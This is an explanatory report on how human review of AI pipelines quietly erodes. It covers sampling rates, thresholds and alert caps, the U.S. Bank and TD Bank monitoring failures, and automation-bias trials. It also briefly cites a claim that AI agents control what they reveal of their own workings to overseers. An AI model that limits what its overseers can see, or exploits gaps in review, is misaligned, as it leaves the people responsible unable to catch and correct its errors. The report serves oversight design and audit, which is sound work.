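# Detecting the quiet withdrawal of human review from AI pipelines

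## What human review of an AI system consists of, and how it can shrink unannounced

Human review of an AI system is a step at which a person examines something the system has produced and can change or stop it. Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a diagnosis, a loan, an interview or a benefit, and many of them promise that a person checks the result. Checking takes staff time and can dwindle over months or years while the promise stays the same. A quiet withdrawal is an unannounced fall in human review below what an organisation has promised or reported.

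An AI pipeline is the series of steps from the data entering a system to its output affecting someone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example. Software analyses a CT scan of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist then reads the marked scan and makes the diagnosis, and treatment follows. The radiologist's reading is the review step. In addition, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a safety officer monitors the software's accuracy for drift. A hospital may count all three roles as "human oversight", though usually only the radiologist reading the scan can correct an error before treatment starts.

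### In, on and over the loop

Practitioners describe these positions with the metaphor of a loop. *Part I: 'Human-in-the-Loop' Is Not a Magic Wand* (Shepherdson, 2026), an article for compliance staff, defines three of them. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, as when a lawyer signs off a clause drafted by an AI. A human on the loop watches the system act within limits and intervenes when something goes wrong. A human over the loop sets the rules and sees aggregate information about the system. At this level, a governance committee approves high-risk uses, model owners follow performance and incidents, and senior managers can pause or retire the system.

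The vocabulary is not standard. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" for the same supervisory role. The European Union's ethics guidelines, which In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* summarises, have "human-in-command" as the third position. A company that reports a human over the loop may therefore mean an operator at a live dashboard or a committee that meets occasionally.

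Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the loop metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output takes effect, the person is in the loop and acts as a gate. If the output goes ahead, the person is on the loop and acts as a switch, able to redirect a process that runs without them. The difference can be small in practice. On a well-known scale of automation, one level has the computer act if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux point out that this single step turns a gate into a switch. In a software product, the step might be one changed setting.

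The test also shows where the withdrawal of review can go unnoticed. If reviewers in the loop stop working, outputs pile up and somebody notices within a day or so. Review in that position can shrink quietly only if something still releases the outputs, such as a person who clicks without reading. If reviewers on the loop stop watching, outputs flow as before. People over the loop are even further from individual decisions. Baum and Laux note that periodic reviews of past decisions and limits set in advance shape how the system will behave but cannot correct an individual decision that has already gone out.

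A reviewer's position in the pipeline is, by itself, weak evidence of the quality of the review. Someone who approves everything without reading it is still in the loop, but is not an overseer in the sense that Baum and Laux draw from the EU's AI Act.

### What a reviewer needs

To be useful, a reviewer needs evidence about the case, time to weigh it, the competence to judge it and the power to change the outcome. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive a similar list from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account, a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), the person knows about both the danger and the action (epistemic access), can carry the action through (self-control) and wants to do so (fitting intentions).

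They leave time and competence off their list, treating competence as something that makes the conditions more likely to hold and time pressure as something that undermines them. A reviewer with a few seconds cannot learn enough about the case, and an override button that works for a split second gives hardly any power. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, builds on this work in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which advises organisations to provide enough time, training and expertise and to protect staff who override the system.

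Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. Evidence is the usual gap with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of such agents, describes a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in a later command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a human in the loop helps only if that person can see into the process independently, and that agents currently control what they show of their own workings. In content moderation, time is short. The EDPS notes that people must judge flagged posts within seconds.

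Reviewers can lose the power to change a decision even where the rules grant it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each received. The rules let advisers override the category. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records against welfare claims, staff had the power to stop a wrong debt notice. Many passed the notices on without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. These staff lacked the intention to review properly, more because of incentives across the agency than because of their own character.

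### Counting the errors that escape

How much review does a given arrangement deliver? *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 workshop paper, finds no standard that an examiner could easily apply, and describes an awkward choice between checklists that may not work and expensive experiments in each setting. Three rates make the question more tractable:

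- **Coverage** is the share of AI outputs that reach a person.
- **Catch rate** is the share of wrong outputs reaching a reviewer that the reviewer recognises as wrong.
- **Authority** is the share of recognised errors for which the reviewer's objection changes the outcome.

Multiplied together they give the effective review rate, the share of all AI errors that human review stops. The rest get through:

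escaped errors = errors × (1 − coverage × catch rate × authority)

This is an unofficial measure devised for this report. It is consistent with the framework of Gaube and colleagues, who divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Catch rate measures how well reviewers monitor individual cases, and authority measures how often their interventions succeed.

The table describes a hypothetical organisation that makes 100,000 decisions a month with an AI system, of which 2%, or 2,000, are wrong. Its written policy says that a person reviews every decision. In the first row, the organisation follows that policy and its reviewers are fairly attentive. In the last row, the written policy is unchanged, but four fifths of the decisions no longer reach a reviewer and the reviewers look less closely at the rest.

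| Situation | Coverage | Catch rate | Authority | Errors stopped | Errors escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review as promised | 1 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1,330 | 670 |
| Reviewers less attentive | 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 570 | 1,430 |
| Fewer cases reach them | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 266 | 1,734 |
| Both changes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 114 | 1,886 |

Because the rates multiply, a high rate cannot make up for a low one. In the last row, reviewers still prevail in 95% of their objections, which would look good in an annual report, but review as a whole stops fewer than 6% of the errors.

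When an organisation sends risky cases to people first, as many do, coverage should be measured as the share of *errors* that reach a person, because the share of outputs can overstate or understate it. If the riskiest fifth of decisions contains 60% of the errors, coverage is 0.6. With a catch rate of 0.7 and authority of 0.95, 1,202 errors then escape, compared with 1,734 if coverage is entered as 0.2. If the system selects cases by its own confidence and is often wrong when its confidence is high, the reviewed fifth might contain only 5% of the errors, and 1,934 would escape.

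When staff time is fixed, reviewers can cover more decisions only by spending less time on each, which lowers the catch rate. Suppose a careful check takes three minutes and a reviewer has 150 working hours a month. Checking all 100,000 decisions then takes about 33 people. If the organisation employs ten, it can give three minutes to 30% of the decisions or 54 seconds to each of them. If a manager cuts the team but still insists on full coverage, the catch rate falls, which is much harder to see than a drop in coverage. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, also lowers the catch rate.

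The formula omits the errors that reviewers add. Reviewers sometimes overrule a correct output, and Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce inaccuracy and bias. A full assessment would subtract these added errors from the errors stopped. The organisation also cannot calculate the catch rate from its approvals, because missed errors and correct outputs are both recorded as approved.

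### When a reduction becomes a quiet withdrawal

Reducing human review can be reasonable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent that takes long chains of them, and proposes that developers relax approval requirements once performance data show that the agent is reliable. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a 2026 study of industry practice, nearly all practitioners described human approval as today's default, and many foresaw a move to human-on-the-loop supervision. One, from the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. For an interviewee in defence surveillance, national law blocked that step because it holds humans responsible for lethal decisions.

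If a better model cuts the error rate in the example from 2% to 0.5%, only 500 decisions a month are wrong. Even with as little review as in the last row of the table, about 470 of those errors escape, fewer than the 670 that escaped under full review of the older model. An organisation in that position has a good case for reducing review and can make it openly.

The fault in a quiet withdrawal is the gap between stated and actual review. Even in a month when nobody is harmed, customers, regulators and business partners are relying on a check that has mostly gone. If the mix of cases changes and the error rate climbs back to 2%, they will not know that reviewers are likely to catch few of the errors. This can happen without deceit, and without anyone deciding to end human review. For example, one team raises a threshold, another leaves two posts vacant, and the reviewers get used to a system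 that is nearly always right.

A gap of this kind requires a statement precise enough to be false, and "there is a human in the loop" hardly is. It would be true in every row of the table, at least for the cases that still reach a reviewer. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the phrase for this vagueness. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes AI systems look as good as possible by mentioning a human without disclosing what the human achieves. They also object to the metaphor. A robot's control system has a real loop, in which sensors send information to a controller that sends instructions back to the motors, and a person can be part of that loop. A loan decision has no such return path, so "in the loop" can take on its everyday meaning of being kept informed, which implies no control.

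Wilson and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Ben Green, who found in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms rest on an untested assumption that people can do the job, and let agencies adopt flawed systems while avoiding blame. They add evidence from a survey of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. This suggests that adding a reviewer can make decisions worse, but it does not show that review is futile. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators did find the errors of automated systems. Wilson and colleagues ask only that anyone who hears the phrase ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. The effective review rate is one way to measure that effect.

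### Why incidents are a poor alarm

An organisation that relies on harm to reveal the withdrawal of review will usually find out late. Suppose that one in 10,000 escaped errors leads to a complaint that somebody traces back to the AI system, and that such complaints arrive about once every fifteen months with review as promised and about once every five months after the withdrawal. There is still about a one in three chance that none arrives in the first six months after the withdrawal. A complaint that does arrive is weak evidence of the change, because one would occasionally have arrived under the promised review too.

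That calculation is optimistic because it assumes complaints arrive at once. If software misses a tumour and no radiologist looks for it, the error may take years to become apparent. Many affected people never complain because, as the EDPS observes, people do not always know that an automated system took part in a decision about them. A bank's rejection letter, for example, may not mention the system.

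Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated satisfactory use raises people's reliance on a system faster than the evidence warrants, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but the example above shows how internal figures could encourage the same complacency. Reviewers are often an organisation's main source of information about errors. When their corrections fall from 1,330 a month to 114 while the model remains as faulty as before, a manager who sees only the correction counts will conclude that the model has improved.

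## How sampling rates, thresholds and alert caps cut the share of outputs a person sees

The share of outputs a person sees usually depends on a few settings. An organisation that cannot check everything needs a rule for choosing what to check, which its software applies to each output. If somebody changes the rule, or the volume of outputs grows, that share can fall steeply while reviewers handle the cases they still receive as before.

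In the human-review service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, a very small edit can reduce the share of outputs a person sees. Customers who moderate images with Amazon's software set the review conditions in a short configuration file, whose format is given in AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition*. One setting is a confidence threshold, which can send an image to a person when the model's confidence in its label is below 60, for instance. Another is a random sampling percentage between 0.01 and 100, and changing it from 5 to 0.5 removes nine tenths of the sampled reviews. Thresholds can also leave gaps that are easy to overlook. In one of AWS's examples, people see every image given a certain label with confidence below 60 and 5% of those above 90, but none of those from 60 to 90.

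Lowering a threshold cuts coverage when people review the outputs below it, such as those the model is unsure of. In an alert system, where people review the most suspicious cases, raising the threshold cuts coverage. Coverage can also fall when the threshold doesn't change. If people review every output with a confidence score below 80, and a new version of the model scores nearly all its outputs above 90, they will see very little, whether or not the new version is more accurate.

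A cap limits the number of cases that people review in a month, however many qualify. The software usually ranks the cases and sends reviewers those at the top. When volume doubles, a case that would have ranked 400th may rank 800th. Under a cap of 500, nobody would then review it, although it is just as suspicious as before.

When volume grows but staffing doesn't, the team's capacity acts as an unwritten cap on reviews. A team that can check 5,000 outputs a month covers 10% of 50,000 outputs but only 2.5% of 200,000, while its monthly count of completed reviews stays the same. This decline is probably the hardest to spot, because nobody made a decision that an auditor could find.

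### How factories reduce inspection and restore it

Manufacturers worked out long ago how to check less without losing track of quality. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a random sample from a batch of goods, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot according to the number of defects in the sample. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), which the department has since cancelled, applied the method to data, records and administrative procedures as well as to goods. It had three levels of inspection and fixed rules for moving between them:

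| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | The last ten lots all passed with few defects in total, production is steady, and those responsible want the reduction |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails or passes only narrowly, production becomes irregular, or other conditions call for it |
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of any five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
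| Tightened to a complete stop | Five lots in total fail under tightened inspection; sampling resumes only after corrective action |

The rules deliberately require ten good lots before a supplier earns lighter inspection, but withdraw it after one bad lot. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), keeps this principle. It treats tightening as an automatic protection for the consumer and reduction as an incentive that the responsible authority may grant or withhold. Under the 1989 rules, a shortage of inspectors was never sufficient grounds for reducing inspection.

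AI outputs usually arrive in a stream rather than in lots, so the nearest equivalent is continuous sampling. Another US military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, gives a simple procedure for it. Inspectors start by checking every unit. After a set number in a row without a defect, they check only a fraction. They return to checking every unit if they find a defect, if production stops for more than three operating days, or if the units no longer all have the same configuration.

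Suppose an organisation applied this to an AI system, dropping to a 10% sample after 100 correct outputs in a row. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers recognise every error, they will check about 15% of outputs in the long run. If the error rate rises to 2%, they will check 46%, and at 5% they will check 95%. Checking increases without anyone having to notice the deterioration or argue for more staff, though someone must still supply the extra reviewers. The increase also depends on reviewers recognising errors. If they recognise only three in ten, they will check only about a third of outputs at a 5% error rate.

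Relaxing inspection after good results is a popular idea. The Singapore Consensus, for example, proposes relaxing approval requirements as an AI agent proves reliable. But AI pipelines may not restore inspection after bad results. None of the conditions that AWS documents for image moderation raises the sampling percentage after reviewers find errors, so it stays where the customer set it. Customers could write a separate rule to raise it, but one product's documentation cannot show how many have.

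AWS announced in *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* that it would close the service to new customers from 30 July 2026, so they will have to set up their review rules elsewhere. Google withdrew a similar service for documents after 16 January 2025, and Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* recommended partner companies that could help customers implement human review. These closures are not evidence that companies review less.

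The factory rules also assume a stable process. ISO intends its standard for one producer using one production process, and a producer with several processes must apply it to each separately. For an AI system, a new model version or a new kind of customer is arguably a new process, and past good results are weak evidence of how it will perform. Following *MIL-STD-1916* would mean returning to full review after every model update. In the example above, with 0.5% of outputs wrong, reviewers would need only about 130 checks on average to get back to sampling.

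### Fewer checks, fewer errors found

Without a rule for restoring the sampling rate, cuts in sampling can justify further cuts. For example, suppose an AI system produces 50,000 outputs a month, of which 0.5%, or 250, are wrong. The table shows what reviewers would find at three sampling rates if they recognised every error they saw.

| Sampling rate | Outputs checked | Errors expected in the sample | Chance of finding none | What a sample without errors supports |
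|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 25 | Almost nil | Error rate below 0.06% |
| 1% | 500 | 2.5 | 8% | Error rate below 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.25 | 78% | Error rate below 6% |

Each cut makes the remaining checks look more like a waste of money to a manager who judges the system by these counts. Reporting errors as a share of the outputs checked would correct that impression at a sampling rate of 1%, where the share stays around 0.5%. It would not help at 0.1%, because a sample of 50 contains no errors in most months.

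The last column comes from the rule of three. If a fraction *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. A reviewer who checks *n* outputs and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule when a side effect never appears in a trial, because the drug could still cause it.

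If reviewers check 50 outputs and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 6%. They can't rule out 3,000 errors a month, twelve times the true figure. If the error rate quadrupled to 2%, a month's sample would still contain no errors 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error at the original rate of 0.5%, reviewers would need to check about 600 outputs, which takes a year at 50 a month. All these figures get worse if reviewers miss errors. If they caught only 30% of the errors in their sample, they would report no errors in 93% of months at the original rate, and the upper bound would rise to about 20%.

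How well a random sample measures an error rate depends much more on the number of outputs checked than on the percentage. A 0.1% sample of 50 million outputs is 50,000 checks, which is plenty for measuring an error rate but would stop at most one error in a thousand. Organisations that describe a small random sample as human review are blurring the difference between measuring errors and preventing them.

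Thresholds create the same feedback but let reviewers see even less. If people see only the outputs that the model is unsure of, they will never find an error among the confident ones, however many cases they review and however carefully. The remedy is below-threshold testing, in which people review a sample of the cases that the system's rules would have kept from them. U.S. Bank ran such tests for about five years, then stopped after they showed that its investigators were missing a great deal.

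### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Software scans the transactions and raises alerts, which investigators examine to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report. In 2018 U.S. Bancorp, the parent of the country's fifth largest bank at the time, settled criminal charges over how it had run this process. As part of the settlement, it accepted that the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York was true, which makes this an unusually well documented case of shrinking coverage.

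The software, SearchSpace, was an older, largely rule-based product. It ran 22 fixed rules, called queries, and a separate tool that scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer. As with a modern AI system, people could act only on what the software passed to them.

When the bank began using SearchSpace in 2004, the vendor recommended setting the scoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. The bank reviewed 1,500 a month at first. By 2009 it had cut the number to 500, even though the bank had grown. The usual justification in internal memoranda was that investigators should concentrate on the queries, which were better at finding suspicious activity. Yet the bank also capped alerts from the six queries that produced the most.

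Staffing drove these decisions. For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32. As early as 2005, the bank acknowledged in internal documents that staffing increasingly determined the limits, and called this a "risk item". In 2010 employees designed a database to track subpoenas and other legal demands about customers, and expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer replied that taking on these alerts was not practical until there were staff to handle them.

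Bank staff used a "triage" process to choose which alerts from several wire-transfer queries to investigate, and the bank did not write the process down until a regulator asked about it in 2014. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers triggered wire alerts, though some may have been counted twice. Investigators reviewed fewer than 100, or less than 0.2%. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) also describes a rule that stopped the queries from raising a new alert on an account for 90 days after an earlier one, however suspicious the account's activity became. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating.

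Few of these problems would have been visible in the bank's output. In late 2009 it expected to file 47% more suspicious activity reports than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff, so an outsider counting reports would have seen a busier programme. The investigators were finding plenty in the cases they received, but too small a share of the bank's activity reached them.

#### What the tests found and why they stopped

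A cap is defensible if nearly all the alerts just below the cut-off are innocent, because more investigators would then achieve little. From at least 2007, the bank tested this on several queries. Investigators took a sample of alerts just below the cut-off and handled them as if they had been above it.

In a memo of December 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer reported that 17 of 47 such alerts had led to a suspicious activity report. The memo gives this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. By the rule of three, a sample this small would prove little if it had turned up nothing, but 17 hits put the true rate at very roughly a quarter to a half. The officer warned that a regulator could easily argue for investigating more alerts, and asked for a meeting about staffing, but got no answer. After a second memo the following April, the bank hired two investigators.

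The results did not improve. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported that rates for the four queries tested had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but lacked the staff to review the extra alerts. In about April 2012 the bank stopped testing.

The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them. The employee wrote instead that most of the suspicious customers found below the threshold would eventually move above it and come up for review anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, in which fewer than half had moved, and did not account for the delay for those who did.

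Under the factory rules, results like these would have triggered tighter inspection. The bank instead stopped taking the measurement and kept the alert cap. After that, nobody inside the bank regularly produced evidence that its thresholds were wrong.

A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the limit on the scoring tool's alerts. In February 2013 staff replaced the fixed number with score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The bank had formally moved from a quota to a threshold, as regulators wanted, but investigators saw about as many cases as before. The caps on the queries stayed until 2014. The settings alone would not have shown that the new thresholds kept the number of alerts about the same. An examiner would have had to compare the number of alerts before and after the change,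 or ask how the bank had chosen the thresholds.

#### How it came out

The OCC had repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents with monthly alert targets and the results of below-threshold tests. But officials did not disclose that resources determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how the bank managed its alerts. In 2013 the former anti-money-laundering officer described the programme to another senior manager as "smoke and mirrors". That same year, new compliance officers drafted a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the programme's weaknesses. The chief compliance officer reviewed the draft and removed the references to the caps.

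The OCC had recommended an independent check of the software, which might have helped. Instead, the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the evaluation himself and had a colleague sign that he had read it.

In early 2014 a new OCC examiner, who had previously worked at the bank, found evidence that it was restricting alerts and began asking questions. Some staff avoided answering fully for months. The new anti-money-laundering officer then told the new chief risk officer that the OCC had not known about the practice, contrary to what the chief compliance officer had led him to believe. The bank hired outside lawyers to investigate. By then it had been limiting alerts for about ten years and had not run a below-threshold test for two years. A consultant effectively resumed the testing by sampling 68 accounts that queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the limits. FinCEN reports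 that the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the unusual activity in 26 of them, or 38%.

Under a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank also reviewed past transactions, mostly in six-month periods. This look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late suspicious activity reports, covering about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports, covering more than $318 million, to the suppression of alerts. Others had different causes, such as the bank's failure to monitor Western Union transfers by people who were not its customers. Because the look-back covered only a fraction of the years in question, the full number of late reports caused by suppression was presumably much higher.

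About 9% of the look-back alerts led to a report, far below the 30% to 80% in the earlier tests. The figures are compatible because the tests covered four queries and took alerts from just below the threshold, where suspicious cases are likely to be densest, while the look-back ranged more widely. A similar test on an AI system should sample the whole unreviewed range as well as the part just below the threshold. Results from just below the threshold show whether to move it, but would probably overstate the total number of missed cases.

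*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* lists a $528 million penalty, consisting of a $453 million forfeiture and $75 million to the OCC. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York agreed to defer prosecution for two years. FinCEN collected another $70 million, and a Federal Reserve penalty brought the total to $613 million, according to U.S. Bancorp (2018). FinCEN noted that it had already told the industry it considered capping alerts based on staffing reckless. It also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

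### Transactions that TD Bank never screened

Investigators at U.S. Bank saw too few of the alerts that its software could have raised. At TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, most transactions never went through the monitoring software. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy charges that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* records that the bank and its parent agreed to pay $1.8 billion.

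According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* in that case, the bank's automated monitoring left out domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank and many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it excluded 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion. Many of these were low-risk, and no bank has people read every payment. But such a bank could have investigated every alert and reported complete coverage, because the excluded transactions could not raise alerts. A coverage figure is therefore of little use unless the organisation states what it counted as the total.

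Some of the gap came from decisions that were supposed to be temporary. Around 2011 the bank switched off several rules for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate and restore them. They stayed off until late 2022, and two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in the meantime. From 2014 to 2022 the bank added no new rules and removed at least nine. With almost all of the few changes it made, it deliberately reduced the number of alerts to save the cost of reviewing them. Executives expected the compliance budget, like every other budget, to stay flat each year while the business grew.

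Other transactions went through the software without any real chance of raising an alert. In 2020 the bank added payments made through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two existing rules. The rules flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. The bank limited personal customers to $10,000 on Zelle in any 30 days, so the rules covered activity that, in the department's words, "effectively could not occur through Zelle". In July 2021 executives told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle with these rules. This was literally true, but to discover that the rules had little chance of flagging Zelle payments, an examiner would have needed to compare the thresholds with the payment limit or see how many alerts Zelle payments had raised.

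TD Bank's managers also had a recent warning. In February 2018 an unnamed American bank, evidently U.S. Bank, settled a case that rested partly on its decision to stop testing its thresholds. A senior TD compliance executive discussed the settlement with an oversight committee and assured it that TD did a lot of analysis below the threshold of each rule. By then TD had effectively stopped this analysis because of competing priorities and limited resources. From 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

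## How review turns into rubber-stamping

An organisation can leave its thresholds and caps unchanged, send every output to a person, and still lose most of its human review. Coverage stays at 100% while the catch rate falls. In the extreme case, reviewers rubber-stamp outputs, approving them without examining them. Trust in the system, boredom, time pressure and software that makes agreeing easier than disagreeing all push reviewers towards rubber-stamping, even if they don't intend it. A manager who tracks only the settings and the number of completed reviews will see no change.

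### The pull of a wrong recommendation

Experiments on automation bias usually compare how well people do when a recommendation is right and when it is wrong. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested score beside each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

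| Radiologists | Scored correctly, suggestion right | Scored correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly a catch rate. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group scored fewer than half of these images correctly. The size of the effect could be different in a real clinic, because the researchers made up the suggestions, the readings had no consequences for patients, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use.

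A missing warning can mislead people too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the software failed to mark was 71% unaided and 39% with the software. The study was small, and its organisers had raised the share of software errors in the test set.

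There is little evidence that training reviewers prevents rubber-stamping, though it is the obvious remedy. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with the help of a language model. Those whose model gave seriously wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those given its normal advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

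Human advice can cause the same problem. In another study, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Seeing a colleague's answer first would probably bias a reviewer too.

Patients do not necessarily do worse with AI. In a Swedish screening trial with almost 106,000 women, readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Total detection can rise even if readers become worse at catching the software's mistakes. A hospital that measures only total detection will not notice this decline until the software deteriorates.

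### Forty-eight doctors and a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues staged such a deterioration in a trial with 48 participants, published as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

The researchers told participants that the software had been 96% accurate in validation. Each participant then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

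Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing. In the first block, they would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, so they rejected more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

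After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Participants had rejected more than half of the wrong recommendations in the last block, yet most had not concluded that the software was failing. An organisation that relies on reviewers to report a faulty model may therefore not learn of the fault for a long time, even if the reviewers are correcting many of its errors.

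Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later check against 38,455 hospital stays showed that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard for them to judge the error rate.

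#### Why answering first did not help

Half of the participants in the heart-sound trial saw the recommendation before they answered. The other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this second approach cognitive forcing, and they expect it to help because the reviewer has already thought about the case when the recommendation appears.

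Answering before seeing the recommendation made no difference overall, and in the last block the group that answered first did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. Their initial, unaided answers were about as accurate for the later sounds as for the earlier ones. But from the second block onwards their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones, so they must have given up more correct answers than incorrect ones after seeing the recommendation.

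Schlicker and colleagues tentatively attribute this to participants losing confidence in their own initial answers sooner than they lost trust in the system. Participants had heard that the software was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as evidence that they were wrong. If so, an independent initial answer helps prevent errors only when the reviewer is willing to stand by it. An organisation that kept the initial answers could still use them, because some were correct where the final answers were wrong.

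The trial covers one narrow task, with no patient to examine or medical history to read. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined total failure with mismatched pictures, so the researchers cannot separate the effects of the two. The main limitation is that the trial measures how people respond as a system gets worse over 40 cases, not how their attention changes over months beside a system that is nearly always right.

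### When errors are rare

Laboratory experiments have trouble reproducing review work in which errors are rare. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong, a session of 40 cases has only an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Researchers raise the error rate to get enough data, so participants have far more reason to be suspicious than reviewers at work do.

If a reviewer handles 200 such cases a day, about one will contain an error. The reviewer is likely to get bored and to learn from experience to disregard their own doubts. Suppose a careful reviewer feels doubt about 70% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases as the system improves.

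| AI error rate | Doubts about wrong outputs | Doubts about correct outputs | Share of doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 2% | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| 0.5% | 3.5 | 50 | 7% |

With the best system, about 14 of every 15 objections the reviewer raises are mistaken. Colleagues who check them will keep finding that the machine was right, so a sensible reviewer starts objecting only when nearly certain. If the reviewer then objects to 1% of correct outputs instead of 5%, and to 30% of wrong ones instead of 70%, objections fall from about 53 per 1,000 cases to 11. Everybody welcomes the drop, and only two more errors per 1,000 cases go uncaught.

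The harm appears when the system deteriorates. If the error rate climbs to 10%, a reviewer who has adapted will stop 30 of the 100 errors in 1,000 cases, when with their old habits they would have stopped 70. Reviewers could readjust if they noticed the change, but most participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice a much steeper one.

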